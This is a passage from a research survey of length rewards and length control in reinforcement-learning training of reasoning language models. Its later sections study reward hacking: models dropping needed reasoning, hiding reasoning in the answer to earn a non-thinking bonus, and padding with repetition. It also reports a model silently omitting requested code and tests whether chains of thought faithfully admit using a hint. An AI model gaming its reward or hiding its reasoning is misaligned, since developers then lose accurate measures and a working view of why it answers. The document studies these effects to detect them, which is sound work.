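*Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, gives a way to restore entropy partway through a run. When entropy has kept falling and reward has stopped improving, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. However, *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) warns that over thousands of tokens, an entropy bonus can raise the probability of many irrelevant words and push the model towards random text, whereas lowering entropy is more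 stable. If the upper-right run fails to recover, the bonus could therefore have added noise instead of useful exploration. Measuring pass@k on a few hundred hard problems would help distinguish the two, because random wording would not increase the number of problems the model can solve.

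## L1: training a model to obey a length stated in the prompt

With most of the methods so far, the developer chooses the model's usual response length. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) lets the user choose it. Aggarwal and Welleck added an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens" to every training problem, drew the number at random between 100 and 4,000, and based the reward partly on how closely the response matched it. Hammoud and colleagues' prompts also include a target length, but it comes from a schedule and is the same for every problem. In *L1*, the same response can be too long for one prompt and too short for another, so the model has to learn to adjust its length to the number.

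Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR and trained it on the same problems its developers had used. To save computing power, they limited responses to 4,000 tokens during training, although DeepScaleR's original training had allowed 24,000.

### The exact and maximum rewards

L1 has two rewards. The exact reward is

$$r_{\text{exact}} = c - \alpha\,|N - \ell|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $N$ is the length stated in the prompt and $\ell$ is the length of the response. The maximum reward treats $N$ as a budget:

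$$r_{\text{max}} = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(N - \ell) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Aggarwal and Welleck set $\alpha$ to 0.0003 for the exact reward. The table assumes the same $\alpha$ for both rewards and a requested length of 2,000 tokens.

| Response length | Exact, right | Exact, wrong | Maximum, right | Maximum, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
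| 300 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0 |

In exact mode, missing the target length by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3 points, and missing it by about 3,333 lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer does. Under the 4,000-token limit, a miss that large is possible only when the target is very short or very long. If the target is 3,600 tokens, a right answer of 200 tokens gets −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly 3,600, so the reward encourages padding.

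In maximum mode, a right answer exactly on budget earns 0.5, and one about 1,667 tokens over earns nothing. The reward falls gradually because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses, and it is set to 0.5 at the budget so that a right answer slightly over budget still earns more than a wrong one.

The maximum reward also strongly penalizes longer responses that fit the budget. Suppose the budget is 3,600 tokens. A method that uses all of it earns half a point for each correct answer, so at 90% accuracy it averages 0.45. A method that uses 1,900 tokens earns a full point for each correct answer, so it needs only 45% accuracy to match.

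The exact reward's length term also applies to wrong answers, so length alone determines the advantages in groups where every answer is wrong, as in the designs that Lee and colleagues warn about. But this term penalises responses for being shorter than the stated length, which averages 2,050 tokens, as well as for being longer. Training therefore doesn't favour ever shorter wrong answers, as it can when shorter responses always score higher.

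### Exact first, then maximum

L1's reward changes partway through training. Aggarwal and Welleck first trained with the exact reward for 700 steps to produce L1-Exact, then trained that model for another 120 steps to produce L1-Max. In the second phase, they kept the exact reward for prompts that asked for an exact length and used the maximum reward for the others, so the model could learn to treat the stated length as an upper limit without losing its ability to match an exact length.

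This order makes sense because many of DeepScaleR's responses initially took thousands of tokens. Under the maximum reward with a budget of 512, every correct answer longer than about 2,179 tokens would have received no reward, leaving many groups with no success to learn from. The exact reward has no lower limit, so a correct answer of 3,000 tokens still scores higher than one of 3,500, even though both are far over the target.

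After 700 steps, the model's responses clustered around the requested length. A typical response missed it by about 18%, so a request for 2,000 tokens might produce responses of 1,640 and 2,360. When the reward changed, right answers of those lengths would have earned 0.61 and 0.39, a difference GRPO could learn from immediately. This may be why 120 steps were enough. However, Aggarwal and Welleck report no run that starts with the maximum-length reward, so the benefit of training in this order is untested.

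L1-Max, the model from the second phase, often did better than L1-Exact with up to half as many tokens, because it could finish easy problems early instead of filling the requested length.

### Accuracy at different lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck mainly compare L1 with S1, an earlier form of budget forcing that also adds the word "Wait" if the model tries to stop too soon. They applied S1 to the original DeepScaleR. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher and more than doubled S1's accuracy, although the paper's introduction puts the largest gain at 20 points. S1 often cuts the model off mid-reasoning, while L1 has learned to reach an answer within the limit. The gap narrows as the limit rises. Accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of length for both methods, with a slope of 0.24 for L1 and 0.37 for S1.

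A more recent experiment suggests that the advantage of training over interruption depends on the task. Zavidnyi and colleagues forced the untrained Qwen3.5-4B to answer at 4,000 tokens. This raised its AIME score by 8.9 points compared with cutting it off, whereas training under that limit had raised the score by 34.8. On GPQA, forcing an answer was enough to gain 56.2 points, apparently because the model had often worked out the answer to a science question well before it stopped reasoning.

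L1 also did well against models that don't reason at length. Averaged over AIME 2025, MATH, AMC and OlympiadBench, L1-Max scored 47.8% with 816 tokens, GPT-4o scored 45.6% with 840, and L1-Exact scored 42.2% with 859. These are good results for such a small model, but all four tests are in mathematics, which L1 was trained on.

To find out what length control costs, Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR further under the same 4,000-token limit without stating a length. On average, L1-Exact scored about 1 point below this model and L1-Max matched it. The loss was larger on AIME:

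| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepScaleR | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| Trained under the limit, no stated length | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |

The L1 rows that don't state a length are presumably for 3,600 tokens, the highest budget in the main tests. Both L1 models scored 3 to 7 points below the model without a stated length. One problem is worth 3.3 points on each exam, so any single difference could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction.

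### How closely responses match the request

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average error was about 3%. This figure compares the average response length with the requested length, so misses in opposite directions cancel. If a user asks for 1,000 tokens four times and gets 750, 900, 1,100 and 1,250, the average error is zero, even though the typical miss is 19%. Aggarwal and Welleck also report the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical miss. The table shows both figures for L1-Exact and for the same model after another 500 training steps with the exact reward.

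| Test material | Average error | Typical miss | Average error, longer training | Typical miss, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| GPQA and LSAT (reasoning) | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

A user who asks for 2,048 tokens on a mathematics problem should therefore expect the response to miss that length by nearly 400 tokens. This is accurate enough to manage average costs but not to guarantee that a particular response will stay within a limit.

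Outside mathematics, the average error was 20–40%. On MMLU, the average error was almost as large as the typical miss, which suggests that the model kept missing in the same direction. The largest errors came at high budgets, where little was left to reason about, so the model was probably stopping early. Stopping early is harmless to someone who only wants to limit the number of tokens.

The longer training made the model follow the stated length much more closely, including on subjects it had not trained on, but slightly lowered accuracy at high budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck think accuracy fell because a model that obeys the length more strictly is less free to write more on harder problems.

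### Why long reasoning can survive

A uniform length penalty discourages long responses on every prompt, so long solutions can become too rare for GRPO to reinforce. This probably happened in Lee and colleagues' collapsed runs. L1 draws target lengths at random, and about half the prompts specify more than 2,050 tokens, so the model keeps producing long responses and earning rewards for them. It can learn to be brief when instructed without losing the ability to write at length.

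L1's results fit this explanation. The same weights score 12.3% on AIME 2025 with 1,024 tokens and 22.5% at the longer setting. The mix of reasoning also changes with length, and words associated with checking and self-correction make up about twice as large a share of 4,096-token responses as of 512-token responses.

In one published example of this checking, the problem asks for the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers. With 512 tokens, L1-Exact reached the last step but incorrectly added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum of 291,600, confirmed its square root, and correctly answered 540.

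Aggarwal and Welleck found that a single longer response almost always beat a majority vote among several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens.

This evidence covers one model of 1.5 billion parameters and lengths up to about 4,000 tokens, so it doesn't show that a model can still reason for 10,000 or 20,000 tokens after this training. The original DeepScaleR averaged 5,914 tokens in Hou and colleagues' tests and scored 8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained under the limit without a stated length. Some of that gap may come from different token limits at test time, since the original scored only 33.8% when Wang and colleagues allowed it 8,000 tokens.

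L1's training limit, which cut off long responses, could still do lasting damage to the model's reasoning at lengths beyond those requested. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that training on artificially cut-off responses reduced a model's ability to use a larger budget, even without reinforcement learning, while training on naturally short responses did not. Random target lengths therefore probably protect long reasoning only up to the longest length that training allows.

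The paper also does not compare L1 with a uniform length penalty. A direct test would be to train DeepScaleR twice under a generous token limit, once with random lengths stated in the prompts and once with a reward that always favours the average of those lengths. If stating the length preserves long reasoning, the first model should do better on hard problems when both models have plenty of tokens.

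The training does seem to be necessary. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models without it largely ignore a budget stated in the prompt.

### Two larger models

The Korean company NAVER Cloud used the same two-phase recipe on a much larger scale. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes about 300 steps with the exact reward to teach length control, then about 100 with the maximum reward to shorten responses where possible. The team chose each budget from 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, instead of drawing any number in a range, to help the model learn faster.

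The report's main text gives no measurements of how well the model kept to these budgets. The benchmark tests allowed at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so they didn't cover the two highest settings. After this stage, the team also trained the model with reinforcement learning from human preferences, which could have weakened its control over reasoning length.

The wider range of budgets makes $\alpha$ harder to choose. At L1's value, a correct 2,000-token answer to a request for 16,384 tokens would lose 4.3 points under the exact reward and gain only one for being correct. A developer would need to lower $\alpha$ or measure the length error as a fraction of the budget.

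Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report a clearer, mostly negative result in *INTELLECT-2*. Their company, Prime Intellect, trained QwQ-32B on mathematics and programming, using volunteers' computers around the world to generate the rollouts. They used L1's exact reward with the same $\alpha$. One run had targets of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the main run had five targets from 2,000 to 10,000. Accuracy on the training problems rose in both runs, but the length penalty fell much more slowly than in earlier trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the model did not learn to keep to a budget.

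Jaghouar and colleagues therefore tested the final model only at 10,000 tokens. It scored 78.8% on AIME 2024 and 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 76.6% and 66.1% for QwQ-32B. The length reward evidently did not ruin the model's reasoning, but these scores don't show whether a shorter setting would have worked.

They suggest that the runs were too short, and that a heavier weight on length might have helped. The second suggestion is less convincing because length already had a large effect on the reward. At $\alpha = 0.0003$, two responses that differ by 3,000 tokens can differ by 0.9 points of reward, nearly as much as a right answer and a wrong one.

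A more likely problem is that the model's responses were often too long for the choice of target to affect training. Suppose three correct responses are 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 tokens long. With a target of 2,000, they lose 1.2, 2.1 and 3.0 points. With a target of 4,000, they lose 0.6, 1.5 and 2.4. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so both targets give the same advantages. Whenever every response is longer than every target, the exact reward acts as an ordinary length penalty, and the model doesn't learn to follow the number in the prompt.

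QwQ-32B averaged 8,763 tokens in Hou and colleagues' tests, so this would have happened often in the run with targets up to 4,000. It would have been less common in the main run, which also learned slowly, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The team used a learning rate less than a third of L1's and tightly restricted the size of updates because large models had become unstable in earlier experiments. The smaller trials probably avoided the problem because their responses were limited to 4,000 tokens and their targets ranged from 500 to 3,000. A developer training a larger model could include targets near the model's usual length from the start and add shorter ones as its responses get shorter.

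### Effort settings and fixed budgets in 2026

A few broad length settings may be easier to teach than an exact length. With Tang and colleagues' three reasoning modes, one large model can still produce both short and long reasoning.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a numerical effort setting that determines how many tokens a rollout may use during training. A linear length penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. This is closer to L1's maximum mode than to its exact mode, because the model gains nothing by filling its budget. Reinforcement learning widened the range of settings over which extra effort improved the results. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, the final model kept improving up to an effort of 512, where it solved 41% of the tasks on the first attempt. L1's mathematics training did not test whether longer work helps on programming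 tasks.

*LACONIC* (2026) simplifies training by fixing the length budget in advance instead of letting the prompt set it. It trains DeepScaleR and automatically adjusts the weight of the length penalty to keep the average response near the budget. In separate 300-step runs with budgets of 1,000, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000 tokens, the average length fell below the budget and then stayed close to it. This suits a service that always allows the same length. A service with several price levels would need to train and store a separate model for each, whereas L1 covers the whole range with one model.

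## How models game a length measure

Length rewards count tokens, but developers want to remove only unnecessary text. A model can lower this count without writing more efficiently, for example by skipping reasoning it needs or moving it to a part of the response that the penalty does not cover. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the reward, though it requires no intent.

### Reasoning that disappears

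*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next from recent clicks, searches and purchases. The model writes a short rationale, then one search query. Because several queries can be reasonable, the team's quality score combined how well the output matched the shopper's real search, how well the shopper's behaviour supported it, and how another language model judged it. The length measure counted only the rationale.

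The team trained the same starting model with different rewards. Hard failures are unusable outputs, such as an empty query or one that names a product with no basis in the shopper's behaviour.

| Reward | Query quality | Hard failures | Responses with a rationale | Median rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 tokens |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 tokens |
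| Fixed length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 tokens |
| Penalty on good queries above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 tokens |
| Full method | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 tokens |

The fixed penalty worked well at first. Quality reached 72.8%, nearly as high as when training on quality alone, with a tenth of the text and a median rationale of 6 tokens. As training continued, the share of responses with a rationale fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped below the baseline. Lee and colleagues' collapsed runs also looked successful at first.

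The final queries scored 0.81 for expression, compared with 0.76 after training on quality alone, so an evaluator that mainly judged fluency would have approved of them. But they scored only 0.39 for support in the shopper's behaviour, compared with 0.76, and 0.40 for logic, compared with 0.74.

Before the model stopped writing a rationale, it went through a stage where the rationale was a single token. The team tested whether this token held a compressed thought. Deleting it lowered quality by 11.1 points and raised hard failures by 15.5 points, but replacing it with a shuffled token changed both by less than 0.25 points. The model needed some token there to move on to the query, but it didn't matter which one. The deletion test alone would have made the token look like very efficient reasoning.

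The full method penalizes only responses that pass the quality checks. It sets a budget for each input from the shorter good responses, and it multiplies the quality score $Q$ instead of subtracting from it:

$$r = Q\,e^{-\lambda C}$$

Here $C$ is the excess length as a fraction of the budget and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Shortening a rationale that is already within the budget does not raise its score. Multiplying by the penalty can still rank a worse query above a better one. With $\lambda = 1$, a query of quality 0.9 that exceeds its budget by 50% gets 0.55, while one of quality 0.6 within its budget keeps 0.6. The team therefore limits the penalty whenever it would reverse a clear difference in quality.

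The team credits the quality checks with bringing the rationale back, but it introduced them together with the budget, so the experiment does not show which was responsible. The scores for the full method may also be somewhat too high, because the same evaluator helped train and test the models.

### When a missing thinking section does little harm

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, also saw reasoning disappear, with much better results. Their powered length penalty gives wrong answers zero and right answers

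$$r = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\ell^{\gamma}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the whole response and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, shortening a right answer from 400 tokens to 200 raises its reward from 1.20 to 1.28. Shortening one from 10,000 to 5,000 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.06. The pressure therefore falls mainly on easy problems, which have short solutions.

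Ling and colleagues trained two DeepSeek reasoning models on 3,200 GSM8K problems. The original model wrote a thinking section in every response. After training, such a section appeared in only 26 of 1,319 responses on GSM8K and 162 of 500 on MATH500, but in all 30 on AIME 2024. The paper does not say which of the two models these counts describe. Here are the accuracy and average tokens of the 7-billion-parameter model at several values of $\alpha$:

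| $\alpha$ | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% / 1,629 | 92.4% / 4,141 | 54.7% / 12,816 |
| 4 | 90.1% / 218 | 91.3% / 1,906 | 55.7% / 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9% / 139 | 88.5% / 1,362 | 50.7% / 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6% / 133 | 78.9% / 816 | 42.3% / 7,242 |

At $\alpha = 2$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on all three tests, from 76.5% to 86.2% on GSM8K, from 82.9% to 85.1% on MATH500 and from 27.7% to 33.3% on AIME. The paper's headline results for this model look slightly better because they combine two settings. The GSM8K and AIME scores come from $\alpha = 5$, where the model scored 81.9% on MATH500, below its original 82.9%.

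Losing the thinking section can be harmless, as in a published example where the problem asks how much more money two friends must raise at a car wash. The original model did two calculations in its thinking section and then explained them again in its visible answer, using 265 tokens in total. The trained model skipped the thinking section and did both calculations once, in its visible answer, using 54 tokens.

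Response length is also a poor indicator of lost accuracy. When $\alpha$ rose from 8 to 10, the average GSM8K response shortened by only 6 tokens, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 9.6 points on MATH500.

Ling and colleagues also warn against subtracting a large penalty from a right answer's reward. A long right answer can then earn little more than a wrong one, so training makes long right answers less likely. Once responses become shorter than the model needs, accuracy drops sharply. Adding a bonus for brevity instead keeps the reward for every right answer at 1 or above. If the length term can change the reward by up to 0.4, the longest right answer earns 0.6 with subtraction and 1.0 with addition, while a wrong answer earns zero either way.

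Adding a bonus has a smaller advantage over subtracting a penalty than it seems. Rewards from 1 to 1.4 have the same proportions as rewards from 0.71 to 1, so the bonus works like a weaker subtracted penalty with larger updates. GRPO's normalization would remove the difference in update size. A large bonus can also favor short methods that are less accurate. At $\alpha = 10$, a right answer of 133 tokens earns 1.87 and one of 400 tokens earns 1.50, so the short method earns about the same average reward even if it is right only 80% as often. This fits the losses in the last row of the table.

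The team abandoned GRPO for RLOO because responses shrank too quickly under GRPO. They attribute this to GRPO magnifying length differences in groups where every response is correct. The same effect probably contributed to the collapses that Lee and colleagues reported.

### Text that moves between the reasoning and the answer

A reward can also change where a model puts its text. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics, science and open-ended requests such as writing tasks. Since a program cannot check open-ended answers, they used a reward model, which is a language model trained to score responses and tends to favour long ones. Without a length penalty, the open-ended answers grew rapidly, while the thinking sections stayed about the same length.

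Zeng and colleagues responded with two penalties. One depends on $d$, the number of tokens by which the answer exceeds the thinking section:

$$p(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le 512 \\ -\dfrac{d - 512}{1{,}536} & \text{if } 512 < d \le 2{,}048 \\ -1 & \text{if } d > 2{,}048 \end{cases}$$

The other subtracts 0.00025 points per token from answers longer than 1,024 tokens and a fixed 1 point from those longer than 4,096. The team doubled the sum and added it to the reward model's score, which runs from −5 to 5.

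| Thinking tokens | Answer tokens | Penalty for the gap | Penalty for the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 1,800 | −0.64 | −0.45 | −2.19 |
| 1,300 | 1,800 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −1 | −2.00 |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 | −1 | −2.00 |

With the penalties, thinking and answers grew together, and answers were shorter than without the penalties. The paper shows this only as curves. It also does not compare the quality of the two models, so the extra thinking may not have been useful. The formula also allows a new kind of gaming. Because the reward model scored only the answer, a model with an 1,800-token answer could gain 1.29 points by adding 1,000 tokens of any text to its thinking section.

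Something like this may have happened when the team trained on open-ended requests alone. The thinking section and the answer both grew abruptly after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. The penalties do not prevent this growth because they stop increasing once the answer passes 4,096 tokens, provided that the thinking section grows with it. Adding mathematics and science problems with checkable answers made the growth gradual.

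A length penalty on reasoning alone might push text the other way, from the thinking section into the answer, but there seems to be no documented case of this. In RecGPT-Mobile-V2, moving reasoning into the answer would have been penalized, because an explanation after the query counted as a hard failure. Lee and colleagues' main penalties also covered only thinking tokens, but total length fell sharply in their collapsed runs, so the models did not simply move their reasoning into the answer.

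There is good evidence that a bonus for not thinking can lead models to move their reasoning into the answer. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined models that choose whether to think before answering. An earlier method, AutoThink, gives a higher reward for a right answer without thinking than for one with it, and classifies a response as non-thinking if the thinking section ends immediately. Some responses ended that section immediately and then reasoned at length in the answer, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". On AIME 2024, responses from AutoThink's first-stage model averaged 10,845 tokens when classified as non-thinking and 11,976 when classified as thinking.

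One remedy is to cap the length of non-thinking responses. AdaptThink, another earlier method, uses the same cap for every question. But a cap that leaves room for a plain solution to a hard problem also leaves room for hidden reasoning on an easy one. Gan and colleagues set a separate cap for each question, at twice the average length of the solutions that the model writes after thinking openly about it. If those solutions average 450 tokens, the cap is 900. A non-thinking response above the cap gets −2 points, even if it is right. These are the results on AIME 2024 for models that started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

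| Method | Cap on non-thinking responses | Share of responses labelled non-thinking | Their average length | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, first stage | None | 22.8% | 10,845 | 27.1% |
| AdaptThink | Same for every question | 44.2% | 4,076 | 29.5% |
| Gan and colleagues | Separate for each question | 1.7% | 995 | 37.7% |

With the separate caps, the model almost always thought openly on AIME, so AMC 2023 is a better test of its non-thinking mode. On AMC, it used that mode for 29.4% of responses, which averaged 859 tokens, compared with 7,159 for the thinking ones. The model's own solutions determine the cap, so it could still raise the cap by writing longer solutions after thinking, although the short non-thinking responses suggest that it did not.

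### Padding and repetition

Rewards that favour longer responses invite padding. In early 2025, many researchers wanted longer reasoning, and two groups documented the problem.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a reward for correctness alone. Responses grew until they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell because many never reached an answer. To control this growth, the team designed a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve. Short right answers earn the most, followed by long right answers, long wrong answers and short wrong answers. Responses that hit the limit receive a separate penalty.

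This cosine reward stabilized both length and accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter model. The result depended on rewarding shorter right answers more than longer ones. When the team reversed this, length grew very rapidly.

Even the normal version led to gaming. It penalized long wrong answers less than short ones, so when the model could not solve a problem, it could reduce the penalty by writing more, most easily by repeating text. After enough training, the model did this on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. It also used "alternatively" less often, which the team took as a sign that it was trying fewer different approaches.

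The team reduced the problem with a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive tokens. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response. A penalty on the whole response would also discourage any useful steps that came before the repetition. However, a model could avoid a penalty on exact repetition by making the same point again in different words.

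*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), from the STILL project, reports that models also exploited rewards designed to encourage length and complex reasoning. One of these rewards counted reasoning actions, such as checking a step. The team capped the count at 20 so that the model would not learn merely to produce the associated keywords. The cap limits the reward for using keywords without the reasoning, but the first 20 still count.

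A target length can also cause padding, even when the aim is to save tokens. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* argues against exact targets because a model could fill the budget with repetition. This is a design argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies equally to L1's exact reward, which can increase when a model adds text to a finished answer. A reward that only penalizes exceeding the budget avoids this incentive.

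### Telling gaming from compression

Legitimate compression removes text that the model did not need. To tell it from gaming, developers need more than the average length and accuracy. Several measurements help:

| Measurement | Legitimate compression | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer tokens, counted separately | Total falls | One part shrinks while the other grows |
| Repeated n-grams | Steady or rarer | More common when length is rewarded |
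| Accuracy on hard problems with a generous token limit | Steady | Falls if needed reasoning has disappeared |
| Support for the answer, scored separately from fluency | Steady | Falls while the text still reads well |

Liu, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label the reasoning in AIME 2024 responses as training with their length rewards progressed. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviour to just above 10%, while the shares of checking and listing cases stayed stable and that of setting subgoals rose slightly. This looks like compression, since the model kept a mixture of methods and mainly abandoned fewer attempts. But the total amount of checking still fell as responses got shorter, as it did with ThinkPrune. Developers therefore still need to test whether accuracy has suffered.

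Counting words such as "wait" is an easy way to find reasoning in an answer, and Gan and colleagues used it, but the count is only a rough guide to how much the reasoning contributes. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three models that can answer with or without a thinking section. They trained them only in the mode without one and did not use a length penalty. As accuracy improved across the trained versions, words typical of the thinking mode became more common in the answers.

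Liu and Honavar tested whether thinking-like processing caused the improvement. They averaged the models' internal activations in each mode and took the difference as a direction from non-thinking to thinking. Training had shifted the non-thinking activations along this direction. In nine trained versions that had improved, reversing the shift during generation removed 54.5% of the accuracy gain on average and 78.9% in the largest case. Changes of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

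Much of the apparent progress with thinking turned off therefore depended on reasoning the models could already do with it on. The method has limits, since the test set had only 120 competition problems and the intervention also made the text more repetitive. But accuracy still fell when the team counted only responses that ended normally.

The experiment also shows that word counts can mislead, because two models can improve equally with different amounts of visible deliberation. Pushing an untrained model towards the thinking mode recovered most of the accuracy gain from training, but it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many of these words per point of accuracy gained.

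*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty based on such a count. The reward for a correct answer falls in three steps as the number of words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" rises. Mathematics and reasoning tasks in thinking mode are exempt, because these words belong there. The penalty may keep stray reasoning out of ordinary answers, but it makes the count less useful for detecting that reasoning, because a model can earn the full reward by dropping the words and keeping the reasoning. A developer who uses this penalty would need a different check, such as comparing the answer's length with that of a plain solution to the same problem.

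## Shortcuts and faithfulness after length-penalty training

Models trained to solve mathematics problems briefly also write less on other tasks, where a skipped step can be harder to notice. Their reasoning may also become less faithful. Reasoning is faithful if it states what determined the answer. Leaving this out would weaken a common safety check, in which a person or another model reads the chain of thought to find out why a model answered as it did.

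### A penalty on right answers only

Much of the evidence comes from a correct-only penalty that researchers introduced in 2025. It uses the same formula as GRPO-λ, which compares each correct answer's length with the average for correct answers to that problem. But it applies to every problem instead of the easiest fifth of each batch, and its weight $\alpha$ is adjustable instead of fixed at 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71.

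The 2025 team used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so $\alpha$ keeps its effect even when every answer is right. When they did divide by it, response length and accuracy both fell sharply within 100 training steps, with $\alpha$ at only 0.05.

The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model. The figures for the trained models are averages over repeated runs.

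| $\alpha$ | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.0% / 1,547 | 93.2% / 4,086 | 56.3% / 12,837 |
| 0 | 92.6% / 1,271 | 92.7% / 3,416 | 54.1% / 11,800 |
| 0.1 | 90.3% / 528 | 91.0% / 2,568 | 53.0% / 10,802 |
| 0.2 | 87.2% / 263 | 89.1% / 2,121 | 52.3% / 9,410 |
| 0.4 | 83.6% / 133 | 84.4% / 1,678 | 49.9% / 8,798 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, responses became 83% shorter on GSM8K but only 27% shorter on AIME. The team attributes this difference to the original model's response lengths varying more on easy problems, which left more room to shorten them. The standard deviation was 36% of the average length on GSM8K and 25% on AIME.

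The team also proved that the penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealized case, where the model can learn any behaviour and has a correct response available for every problem. The best policy in that case is to always give the shortest correct response, which, taken literally, is the answer with no reasoning. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the model will keep its written reasoning, and the disappearance of RecGPT-Mobile-V2's rationales shows that a length penalty can remove it in practice.

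### Shortcuts on other tasks

In a two-week sprint in early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of this penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 mathematics problems, and also trained versions with $\alpha = 0$ for comparison. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but they sampled only one response to each of the 30 problems at each checkpoint, so chance alone would typically move a score of 65% by about 9 points.

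In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong responses, it had checked paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so training had changed how it planned the task as well as how many words it used for each step. When the researchers told it to go step by step, it checked each word again, so it could still use the careful method but no longer always chose it.

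With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The comparison was also with the untrained model, so either the length penalty or the mathematics training could have caused the drop. Comparing with a model trained at $\alpha = 0$ would separate the two effects.

The programming test asked models to move one method out of a class, make it a standalone function and return the complete code. The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B, trained for 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ and then 60 at 0.6, did much worse on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly but often stopped copying the class just before where the old method had been, leaving out everything after it.

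On these two tasks, none of the omitted methods needed editing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed a change, the model's performance fully recovered. They conclude that the model still did the essential part of the task and skipped only the copying. This is a generous reading, because the request was for complete code, and a user who replaced the old file with the answer would lose working methods. The penalty had counted tokens in both the reasoning and the final answer, which may be why the model learned to shorten its answers.

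A language model that read only the chain of thought could not predict that the answer would leave methods out, so a developer would have to check the output to catch this shortcut.

Refusals also became shorter. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, all three models tested, including the 2025 team's 7-billion-parameter model, gave terse refusals more often and explained their refusals less often. Compared with training at $\alpha = 0$, terse refusals rose by roughly 5 points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the R1 model and 3 for Nemotron. The share of requests that the models complied with changed little and in no consistent direction. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a language-model judge found almost no difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information given.

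### Testing whether a model admits using a hint

To measure faithfulness, the sprint's researchers gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU twice, the second time with a hint, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If a model answered C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches to the hinted answer in which the chain of thought uses the hint as a reason for the choice.

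This rate rose with the penalty's weight and the number of training steps. Across checkpoints, it rose roughly in line with how much the models' reasoning on MATH500 had shortened.

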